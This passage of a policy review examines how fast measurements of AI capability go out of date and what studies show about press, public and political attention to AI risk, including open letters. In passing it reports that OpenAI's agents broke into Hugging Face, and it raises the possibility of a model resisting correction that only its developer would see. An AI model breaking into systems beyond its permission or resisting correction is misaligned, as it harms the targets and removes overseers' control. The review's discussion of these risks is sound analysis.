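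The four-month figure comes from MIT Technology Review's account of METR's original chart, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has published both slower and faster estimates for different periods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024.

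| Doubling time | Finding six months old | Finding one year old |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | out by 1.8 times | out by 3.3 times |
| 4 months | out by 2.8 times | out by 8 times |
| 89 days | out by 4.1 times | out by 17 times |

Recent growth in the horizon fits the middle row. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why their international report on AI safety needed an update before its next annual edition. They cite a rise in the horizon from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, which is a little more than threefold in seven months. The formula with T = 4 gives 3.4.

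The formula is more precise than the measurements. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026), so the effect of six months of ageing is not much larger than the error in the original finding. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the limit of its abilities. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November it added much longer tasks.

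An eightfold increase in time horizon does not mean that AI has become eight times as capable, let alone eight times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

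Findings about what AI can't do go out of date fastest, because the next model may succeed where the last one failed. A reassuring briefing can therefore become outdated even if no one made a mistake. Findings about what AI can do last longer. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of network, later models usually can as well, unless their developers add safeguards. Predictions of fast progress become outdated when the predicted date arrives, and anyone can then see whether they came true.

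Specialists' knowledge also ages quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher abandoned her recent forecast for the end of 2026. After February's results, she no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by then. If a METR researcher has to revise her forecast so soon, a policymaker who consults experts once a year will often rely on views those experts no longer hold.

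### Disagreement about timelines

Up-to-date experts still disagree widely about what will happen next, including when AI might design and build its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts this less than a year away, and he thinks such rapid progress would probably kill everyone. OpenAI hopes to have a model that can carry out AI research by March 2028. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, but was not confident about this.

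Naam thinks the forecasts no longer match practice. He compares them with OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict, and the gap was widening. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50 per cent reliability standard because an engineer who fails half the time is not reliable. He also sees no evidence that Mythos was an important step towards broad superintelligence.

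Much of this disagreement is about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that needs judgement. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of publicly available models, which included some of this harder-to-check work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful, though some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

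Zvi and Naam can both quote that update. If Zvi is right, a law that takes two years to pass will probably come too late, but if Naam is right, legislators have time to study the problem first. The update covered only public models, so it can't show what unreleased ones can do.

### Knowledge that lasts

Measurements of AI models age quickly, but much of what policymakers need to know does not change with each new model. People who study regulation know why inspectors can grow too close to the firms they inspect, why staff conceal near misses when they expect punishment, and why companies take more risk when others will pay for the damage.

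Anthropic relied on this kind of knowledge when it compared METR's new role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell used the same comparison against Anthropic, pointing out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He needed no inside knowledge of Anthropic's models to make this criticism, and it will stay relevant when the company replaces those models.

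Good methods also stay useful for a long time. Fithian drew on item-response theory, which researchers developed for human exams long before the current models existed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for timing too few people and for choosing them from too narrow a circle, which are familiar problems in polling. A legislator could ask any witness who cites a test score how many people or tasks the score is based on, and the question would be as useful in five years as it is today.

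Policymakers need frequent updates on what AI can do, but they can learn about liability, inspection and whistleblowing once and use that knowledge for years. A committee that assumes the whole subject is too new for existing expertise will miss these topics, which are the easiest for it to learn.

### Is building models the expertise that matters?

The figures on concentration count the people who build models, which some scholars would reject as a measure of who understands AI's effects. Grundmann distinguishes producing knowledge from guiding action. A doctor, for example, is the expert her patient needs, even though she usually did not discover the treatments she prescribes. He adds that the advice scientists give clients is often only loosely related to their own research. His typology also includes "field experts", who draw their knowledge from experience and can reach governments through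 roundtables and public deliberation.

By this reasoning, expertise on AI is widely spread. A hospital's security manager knows how long it would take to restore the computers after an attack. Labour economists know what usually happens to people who lose their jobs when an industry changes, and call-centre workers can tell when a chatbot is making customers' problems worse. An engineer at a frontier developer may know none of this. If policymakers equate expertise with building models, they let AI companies help decide who counts as an expert on the companies' own products. They may also see AI risk mainly as a technical problem that the builders are best able to solve.

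The objection is right about AI's effects. How much harm a hacking model does depends on how well its targets are defended and how fast they recover, and the model's developer has no special knowledge of either. Outside experience can correct developers' tests even on capabilities, as Naam argues in preferring data from ordinary work to benchmark scores.

Widespread expertise can't replace access to unreleased models. Security managers and call-centre workers see only the models that companies release, and nobody outside Anthropic could have found the effect of its unreleased models on the pace of progress by studying hospitals or labour markets. Loss of control is the hardest risk for outsiders to detect, since the first signs may appear during internal tests and the company may be the only one to see them. A policymaker can ask thousands of people how an attack would affect hospitals, but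 may have to rely on a few dozen to learn whether the newest model resists correction, and most of them work for the company that trained it.

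## Does political attention to AI risk follow press coverage and public debate?

Between 2017 and 2019, members of the US Congress posted more about AI in weeks when newspapers and the public were also paying it more attention. This is reasonable evidence that the three kinds of attention rise together, but much weaker evidence that coverage makes politicians pay attention. The data predate ChatGPT, and the study behind this finding had no separate category for loss of control over AI. Newer studies examine what the press prints about AI risk and how the public reacts, but mostly leave out politicians.

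### What the press prints about AI risk

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language online news articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the negative effects of AI in each article, and it found some in 16,312 of them. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the effects into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

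| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abusive or dangerous material) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can mention several risks. They also exclude articles that reported no harm. Existential risk came up in only about 2.8 per cent of all 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers collected.

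These figures are approximate. GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases that the human coders had put in each of these categories, but in some categories more than a third of its labels differed from theirs. Many of the disagreements were borderline, though the researchers judged about 15 per cent of the labels plainly wrong. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles on AI's harms and left-wing outlets in 6.8 per cent, but with errors of that size, the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

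In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a different list of risks. They sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists. GPT-4o's classifications matched the human coders' much more often than in the first study. Using chi-square tests, which show whether differences between groups are larger than chance would normally produce, the researchers found that countries differed on every category except privacy and security.

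Inequality, job losses and other social, economic or environmental harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of South African articles, 37.3 per cent of American ones and 25.1 per cent of Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse appeared most often in Australia (38.6 per cent) and Britain (38.0 per cent), and least often in the United States (31.1 per cent). The category for failures and dangers of AI systems themselves reached 20.0 per cent in the United States and 21.4 per cent in Israel. These shares are far above the 7 per cent for existential risk in the other study, mainly because this category also includes ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily. Any figure for press coverage of "AI safety" should therefore come with an explanation of what the category contains.

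American outlets also emphasised different AI risks depending on their political leaning. Allaham and colleagues compared 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, using political ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. When covering failures of AI systems, left-wing outlets tended to write about weak safeguards and poor reliability, while right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Misuse appeared in 43.1 per cent of right-wing articles and 36.2 per cent of left-wing ones, but right-wing outlets often meant that the government or technology companies would use AI against conservatives, while left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right material. Two legislators who read different outlets could therefore agree that AI is dangerous but want to prevent different harms. The right-wing figures come from only about 460 articles, so they could change considerably with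 a larger sample.

Both studies probably miss much of what policymakers read. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26 per cent of the articles they had identified for the 27-country study and 17.5 per cent for the six-country one, partly because of paywalls. The German policymakers relied on quality newspapers, which often charge for access. The studies also give a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a short item on a regional news site. Existential risk could be rare in the news overall but prominent in the few newspapers that circulate in a ministry. Neither study measured what politicians read or how they responded.

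### Who writes about AI in Swedish newspapers?

Researchers who study agenda-setting usually compare what the media cover, what politicians discuss and what the public thinks important. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) started from agenda-setting theory but studied only the media, examining who writes opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers and whether those articles are about risk.

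Researchers searched newspaper opinion pages from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, but only 74 focused on it. Three of the researchers read these 74 and decided whether each made a central argument about a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, or a long-term one, such as extinction. They found 31 articles on short-term risk, 11 on long-term risk and 32 with no central argument about risk. Articles on short-term risk increased most after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while those on long-term risk increased only modestly.

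Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people in industry 15 and politicians 14. Campaigners and mixed teams from universities and companies wrote the rest. None of the politicians wrote about long-term risk, and most did not discuss risk at all, though the paper's breakdown of risk by type of author accounts for only 12 of their 14 articles. Computer scientists did not write about long-term risk either. The 11 articles that did came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them. A Swedish politician who followed the opinion pages might therefore have overestimated how many academics feared extinction.

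Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, not a political one, is leading the Swedish debate, in the sense of writing the most articles. They didn't test whether politicians or voters later took up what the academics had written, so the study can't show who followed whom. Professors may dominate the opinion pages on many technical subjects. Without a similar count for a subject such as nuclear power, it is hard to know whether the politicians' 14 articles out of 74 are unusually few.

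A lack of opinion pieces by politicians is also poor evidence that they were not paying attention. Several of the five functions of coverage that the German researchers described, such as early warning, only require politicians to read it.

The researchers had their own views on the subject. One had co-written an article in the sample whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so another coder classified that article.

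### Tweets, newspapers and the US Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, measured three agendas from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected 4,895,518 tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence".

Schiff searched the messages for keywords from three frames. In the innovation frame, AI is a source of economic growth. In the competition frame, it is a contest between countries, especially the United States and China. In the ethics frame, it raises concerns such as bias, rights, accountability and safety. A message could belong to more than one frame, or to none.

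He then counted the messages for each week and estimated how the counts moved together. In simplified form, the model for the public and Congress is

C_t = a + b × P_t + e_t,

where C_t is the number of tweets from Congress in week t and P_t is the number from the public. The last term, e_t, stands for everything else, and Schiff allowed for the fact that a busy week often follows another busy week. If b is positive, Congress tweets more about AI in weeks when the public does. He fitted the same kind of model to each pair of groups and to each frame.

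The table shows his results for a one-standard-deviation rise in the first group's messages, which is roughly an ordinary fluctuation. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Rise in the second group's weekly messages | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public → Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
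| New York Times → Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress → New York Times | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Congress → public | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The effects are small in absolute terms. A 22.4 per cent increase amounts to about one and a half more tweets a week from all of Congress.

Schiff concludes that the public influences policymakers only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side, and has no special influence on ethics. His data only weakly support this distinction. The estimate is 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics. If the two estimates are independent, their p-values imply that the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be chance. Congress posted only about two tweets a week in the ethics frame, which is little data for detecting an effect. It is safer to conclude that Schiff found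 a link for innovation and could not tell whether there was one for ethics.

The model also compares messages from the same week, so it can't show whether Congress or the public acted first within that week. Schiff is somewhat reassured that the public's apparent effect on Congress was far larger than the reverse. But these effects are percentages of very different totals. When Congress was more active, the public posted about 750 more tweets a week, which is only 2.4 per cent because the public was already posting over 31,000.

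He therefore used a second model, a vector autoregression, which covers all three groups at once and uses each group's messages from the previous two weeks to predict the others' later ones. Public activity on Twitter again predicted activity in Congress, and explained 9 to 10 per cent of its variation. The evidence that Congress followed the New York Times is weaker, because the newspaper's estimated effect was smaller and might have been zero.

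But people who used the hashtag #AI in 2017 were hardly typical citizens. Many of them probably worked with the technology or invested in it, and Schiff thinks the group's makeup explains why they wrote so much about innovation. If so, his "public" may partly consist of experts and enthusiasts, and his result may reflect expert commentary as much as public opinion.

Congress did become more interested in ethics during these years. The share of its AI tweets that used the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half, while the public's share grew only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members must have had other reasons for their interest, or heard about the subject from other people. The New York Times may have been a source, since the share of its AI articles that touched on ethics rose from about 70 to over 90 per cent, but its estimated effect was not statistically significant. Private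 briefings, think tanks and members' own staff could also explain the change, but Schiff's data would not capture them.

Tweeting about an issue also takes little effort, and Schiff did not examine votes, bills or what members of Congress believed. His results therefore can't show whether a warning about loss of control, even a widely covered one, would have led Congress to act.

### When one event moves everyone

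On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. A count of headlines and political statements for that week would show both rising, but a single event could explain both, as with the Hugging Face break-in.

More frequent counts would not solve this problem. Suppose that newspapers report an AI release in the week it happens, and that politicians comment a week later because they need time to prepare. If s_t is the importance of the AI events in week t, then

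news in week t = s_t + chance variation,

political statements in week t = s_(t−1) + chance variation.

News coverage can predict political statements without causing them. Imagined politicians might learn about AI releases directly from the companies and never read newspapers, while newspapers respond to the same releases faster than the politicians do. A researcher would then find that last week's news predicts this week's political statements very well, even though the politicians would make the same statements if every newspaper closed.

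In statistics, one series "Granger-causes" another when its past values improve predictions of the other. Despite its name, the test only measures prediction, and the newspapers in this example would pass it. *Triggered* (2026), a study of how outside events affect extremist groups online, faced this difficulty. On the Reddit forum r/News, more news coverage of George Floyd predicted more anger and more posting. But for some other pairs of series, checks on the models failed in both directions. The researchers warned that shared shocks might be responsible, and that the order of events could not be trusted in such cases.

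Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out events of this kind. He considers it plausible that few outside influences other than the media and the public draw politicians' attention to AI. That seems doubtful, especially now that frontier developers can brief officials before releasing a model.

An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher decides who sees the news. Luzia Helfer did this when she showed fictional reports to Dutch and Swiss politicians, and other researchers have sent emails about AI to American state legislators. Researchers could also compare what politicians did after two similar AI incidents, if one of them received less coverage because of a war or an election.

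### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics accept that warnings of extinction get attention, but object that this takes attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* cites an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee made a similar point to policymakers. The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

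Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

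The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points, although this effect was weaker in the third.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, finding instead a rise of 0.11 points, well within chance. In that experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than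 existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public worry less about bias or job losses, but it has little bearing on the objection as it applies to politicians. A minister who worries about two dangers but has time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. A legislature could spend the year on superintelligence and neglect deepfakes even if every member thought deepfakes were more pressing.

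Parliamentary records could help test this. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) introduces a dataset in which a language model sorted speeches from 28 European parliaments by subject. In its comparison of 2017 to 2022, some subjects took up as much as a quarter of a parliament's speeches. Where macroeconomics and the running of government dominated, members had less time for other subjects. With later speeches and narrower categories, researchers could check whether members said less about AI's present harms when they began to say more about superintelligence. They could also run an experiment in which legislators read different headlines and then divide ten committee sessions among AI topics.

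### Did prominent warnings interest the public in regulation?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, but think that talking about extinction is a poor way to get the public to demand such action.

One research team points out that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the open letters of 2023 and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots. In polls over the period, the share of people concerned about loss of control held steady at about 60 per cent. In the team's survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When the team tested messages on 1,063 people, those about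 jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but has experienced nothing like an AI takeover.

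The message test is the more convincing part of the evidence. Search figures are a crude measure, because someone who fears AI may never search for "AI extinction". The trends also cannot show whether concern would have fallen without the warnings. The team set out to find messages that would mobilise people, rather than to find out what people believe. Their results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can make extinction seem more possible without making anyone join a campaign.

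These findings don't show that the warnings failed with politicians. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk was under discussion in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. If the search data are right, leaders were discussing it while the public showed very little interest. Trippenbach and colleagues write that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public cares little about an issue. They take this as a reason to mobilise the public, because they expect technology companies to win otherwise. Their claim also implies that a warning could reach a head of government without first changing public opinion.

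Public opinion may have changed since then, judging by Hickok and Rotenberg's figures on AI and data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. Data centres are local and visible, so the figures seem to fit the team's argument better than they fit the idea that voters had come to fear extinction.

### Counting mentions in Congress and Parliament

Legislators' public statements are one direct measure of political attention to AI risk. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from January 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how worried they were about a risk to humanity. Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members.

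The post names 21 members of Congress who appeared to take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and one independent, Sanders. But seven of them seem to worry mainly or only about losing a race with China. A count of members who mention AGI would therefore not distinguish those who fear the technology from those who take it seriously for other reasons. The members most concerned about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats, though the numbers are small.

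The author checked quotations and some of the scores, but describes the scores as noisy. The exercise also took place eight months before the events of September 2026, so it is now more useful as a baseline. Repeating it with the same models and instructions would show how many members have started to discuss AGI since then, but not why.

At a House hearing on AI, the Republican Dusty Johnson said people had perhaps become numb to headlines about its dangers, but he suspected the day's testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports. This is one politician's impression, but it suggests that hearing from an expert in person can affect legislators who no longer react to the news.

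Britain's House of Lords discussed superintelligence three times in nine days in early 2026. Members raised it in an oral question on 26 January (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces the official record. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive, and the minister replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

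Use of the word "superintelligence" rose sharply in those nine days, and the record suggests that campaigning, rather than a news story, explains the rise. Lord Hunt began by thanking ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, for its support. By July, Berger was leading a ControlAI campaign, backed by more than 125 British lawmakers, to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, as Fortune (2026) reported. ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

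According to Westminster Brief, the MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 similarly thanked two people from PauseAI (another campaign group) and the author of a book about extinction for helping him prepare. These acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than a match between dates, because the politicians say who helped them. They also make the totals harder to interpret. Ten mentions of superintelligence may come from ten politicians who each became worried after reading the news, or from a few whom one organisation had briefed.

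Word counts can also mislead because "loss of control" can refer to borders or public spending, and a member who calls superintelligence a fantasy adds as much to the total as one who fears it. It would be more informative to count individual speakers and record whether each accepted or rejected the warning, and which sources they named, if any. This would show whether concern was spreading beyond the members campaigners had already reached.

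## What do open letters, essays, books and videos achieve?

Politicians who can't evaluate research on AI risk can still see who has signed a statement about it. If Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of rival AI companies all sign the same warning, a minister may reasonably infer that people who understand the evidence find it worrying.

A statement also gives reporters an event to cover, since a thousand people announcing the same worry about AI on the same day is news in a way that one researcher's long-held worry is not. When employees of frontier developers published a joint letter in July 2026, Reuters, Bloomberg, NBC News, Politico and The Information all covered it, according to a list by The AI Daily Brief (2026). Politicians can also repeat a short statement in a speech without explaining the research behind it.

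### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The signatories called on AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and researchers at DeepMind signed the letter, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. The institute's website lists 31,810 signatures.

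No pause followed, but legislators responded within a month. On 17 April, according to Agence Europe, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, called for a global summit. Twelve of them signed *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), which asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene it. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its "core message", which they understood as a need for "significant political attention" to powerful AI, a much weaker demand than a pause. They also promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many purposes).

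The legislators named the letter, but they also wrote that the public release of powerful AI and its rapid improvement had made them reflect on their work, so they might have proposed the same rules without the letter. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said a key goal of the letter had been to "mainstream the conversation" about policymaking and regulation (China Daily, 2023). The letter met that goal, although its main request failed.

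### Why people signed it

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the early signatories who explained their reasons had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Struckman and Kupiec, who did the study for an MIT course, emailed 143 people, mainly early signatories. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories.

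Some people signed the letter despite disagreeing with nearly all of it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong, but expected it to have a public impact because of who else had signed. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

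Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, since each feared that rivals would overtake it if it slowed down alone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and doubted that a thousand signatures would achieve anything by themselves. The software researcher James Koppel was most worried about extinction and argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humanity, while Vardi preferred to deal with "the clear and present danger".

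All the signatories who replied agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none wanted to leave it entirely to the market. They disagreed on how strict the rules should be. Some mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons, while the technology executive Alessandro Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work.

The paper was not peer-reviewed, and only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed, so it doesn't establish what share of all signatories disagreed with the text. Still, it shows that a signature on a long letter is poor evidence that the person accepts any particular claim in it.

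### One sentence and two policies

In May 2023 another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, avoided part of this problem by publishing a single sentence. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but Meta's leaders did not, according to *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organisers checked signatories' identities by email or personal contact.

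The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Politicians could also quote it in support of different policies. Von der Leyen read it in full to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September 2023. She then urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed an international panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science for governments.

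Six weeks later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the same sentence. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he too proposed a global expert panel, but he said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and announced an AI Safety Institute to test models. He said that some experts thought extinction would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. But he argued that leaders had a duty to take the risk seriously and act, because so many of the biggest developers were warning of it.

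Here Sunak relied on who had signed the statement, not on their evidence. He also had other grounds. His government published its own analysis of AI risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence services, and had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce. The statement may have helped to persuade him, or he may have quoted it to justify a decision he had already made. The speech is good evidence that the statement was useful to him, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

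Sunak's speech then put the sentence back in the news. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed to Sunak a claim about the size of the risk. The signatories had claimed only that the risk deserved a similar priority, and Sunak had placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". But experts could respond in public, and on the day of the speech Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, warned in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is a very inexact process.

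### From a ban to a request for tools

The Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in October 2025. Its new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed on the day of release, and the institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

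Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signatories included Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations, and seven former members of Congress from both parties, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Elected politicians can see from Bannon's and Rice's signatures that supporting a ban would not identify them with one party, though the two add nothing to the technical case.

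In 2026, Lord Hunt in his House of Lords debate and Bernie Sanders in his bill made demands similar to the statement's, but the similarity is weak evidence that the statement influenced either of them. Hunt thanked ControlAI, and Sanders's bill left out the statement's conditions for lifting the ban.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that their companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

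The first 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 2 August there were 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi attributes the broad support to careful wording. The signatories asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, used "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. An engineer who thought it was too early to slow down could therefore sign.

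Some reporters missed the distinction. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote more accurately that they wanted tools to slow development if this ever became necessary. A policymaker who saw only the CNN headline would have thought that over a thousand employees were calling for a slowdown, which they had deliberately avoided doing.

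The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of other events. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. Altman was in Washington that week and expected to meet senior White House officials, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. A 60-day deadline under an AI executive order Trump had signed in June was also due to expire on 1 August.

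The White House does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release in early August. The timing is at least as consistent with a response to the June order as with a response to the letter. People in the industry kept talking about pacing for longer, and Amodei made a similar appeal in an essay in September.

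### Scenarios and books

Scenarios and books have to persuade readers with an argument or a story because, unlike open letters, they don't come with a long list of signatories. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a fictional account of a company that automates AI research and then struggles to control the result. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares from the same year, argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

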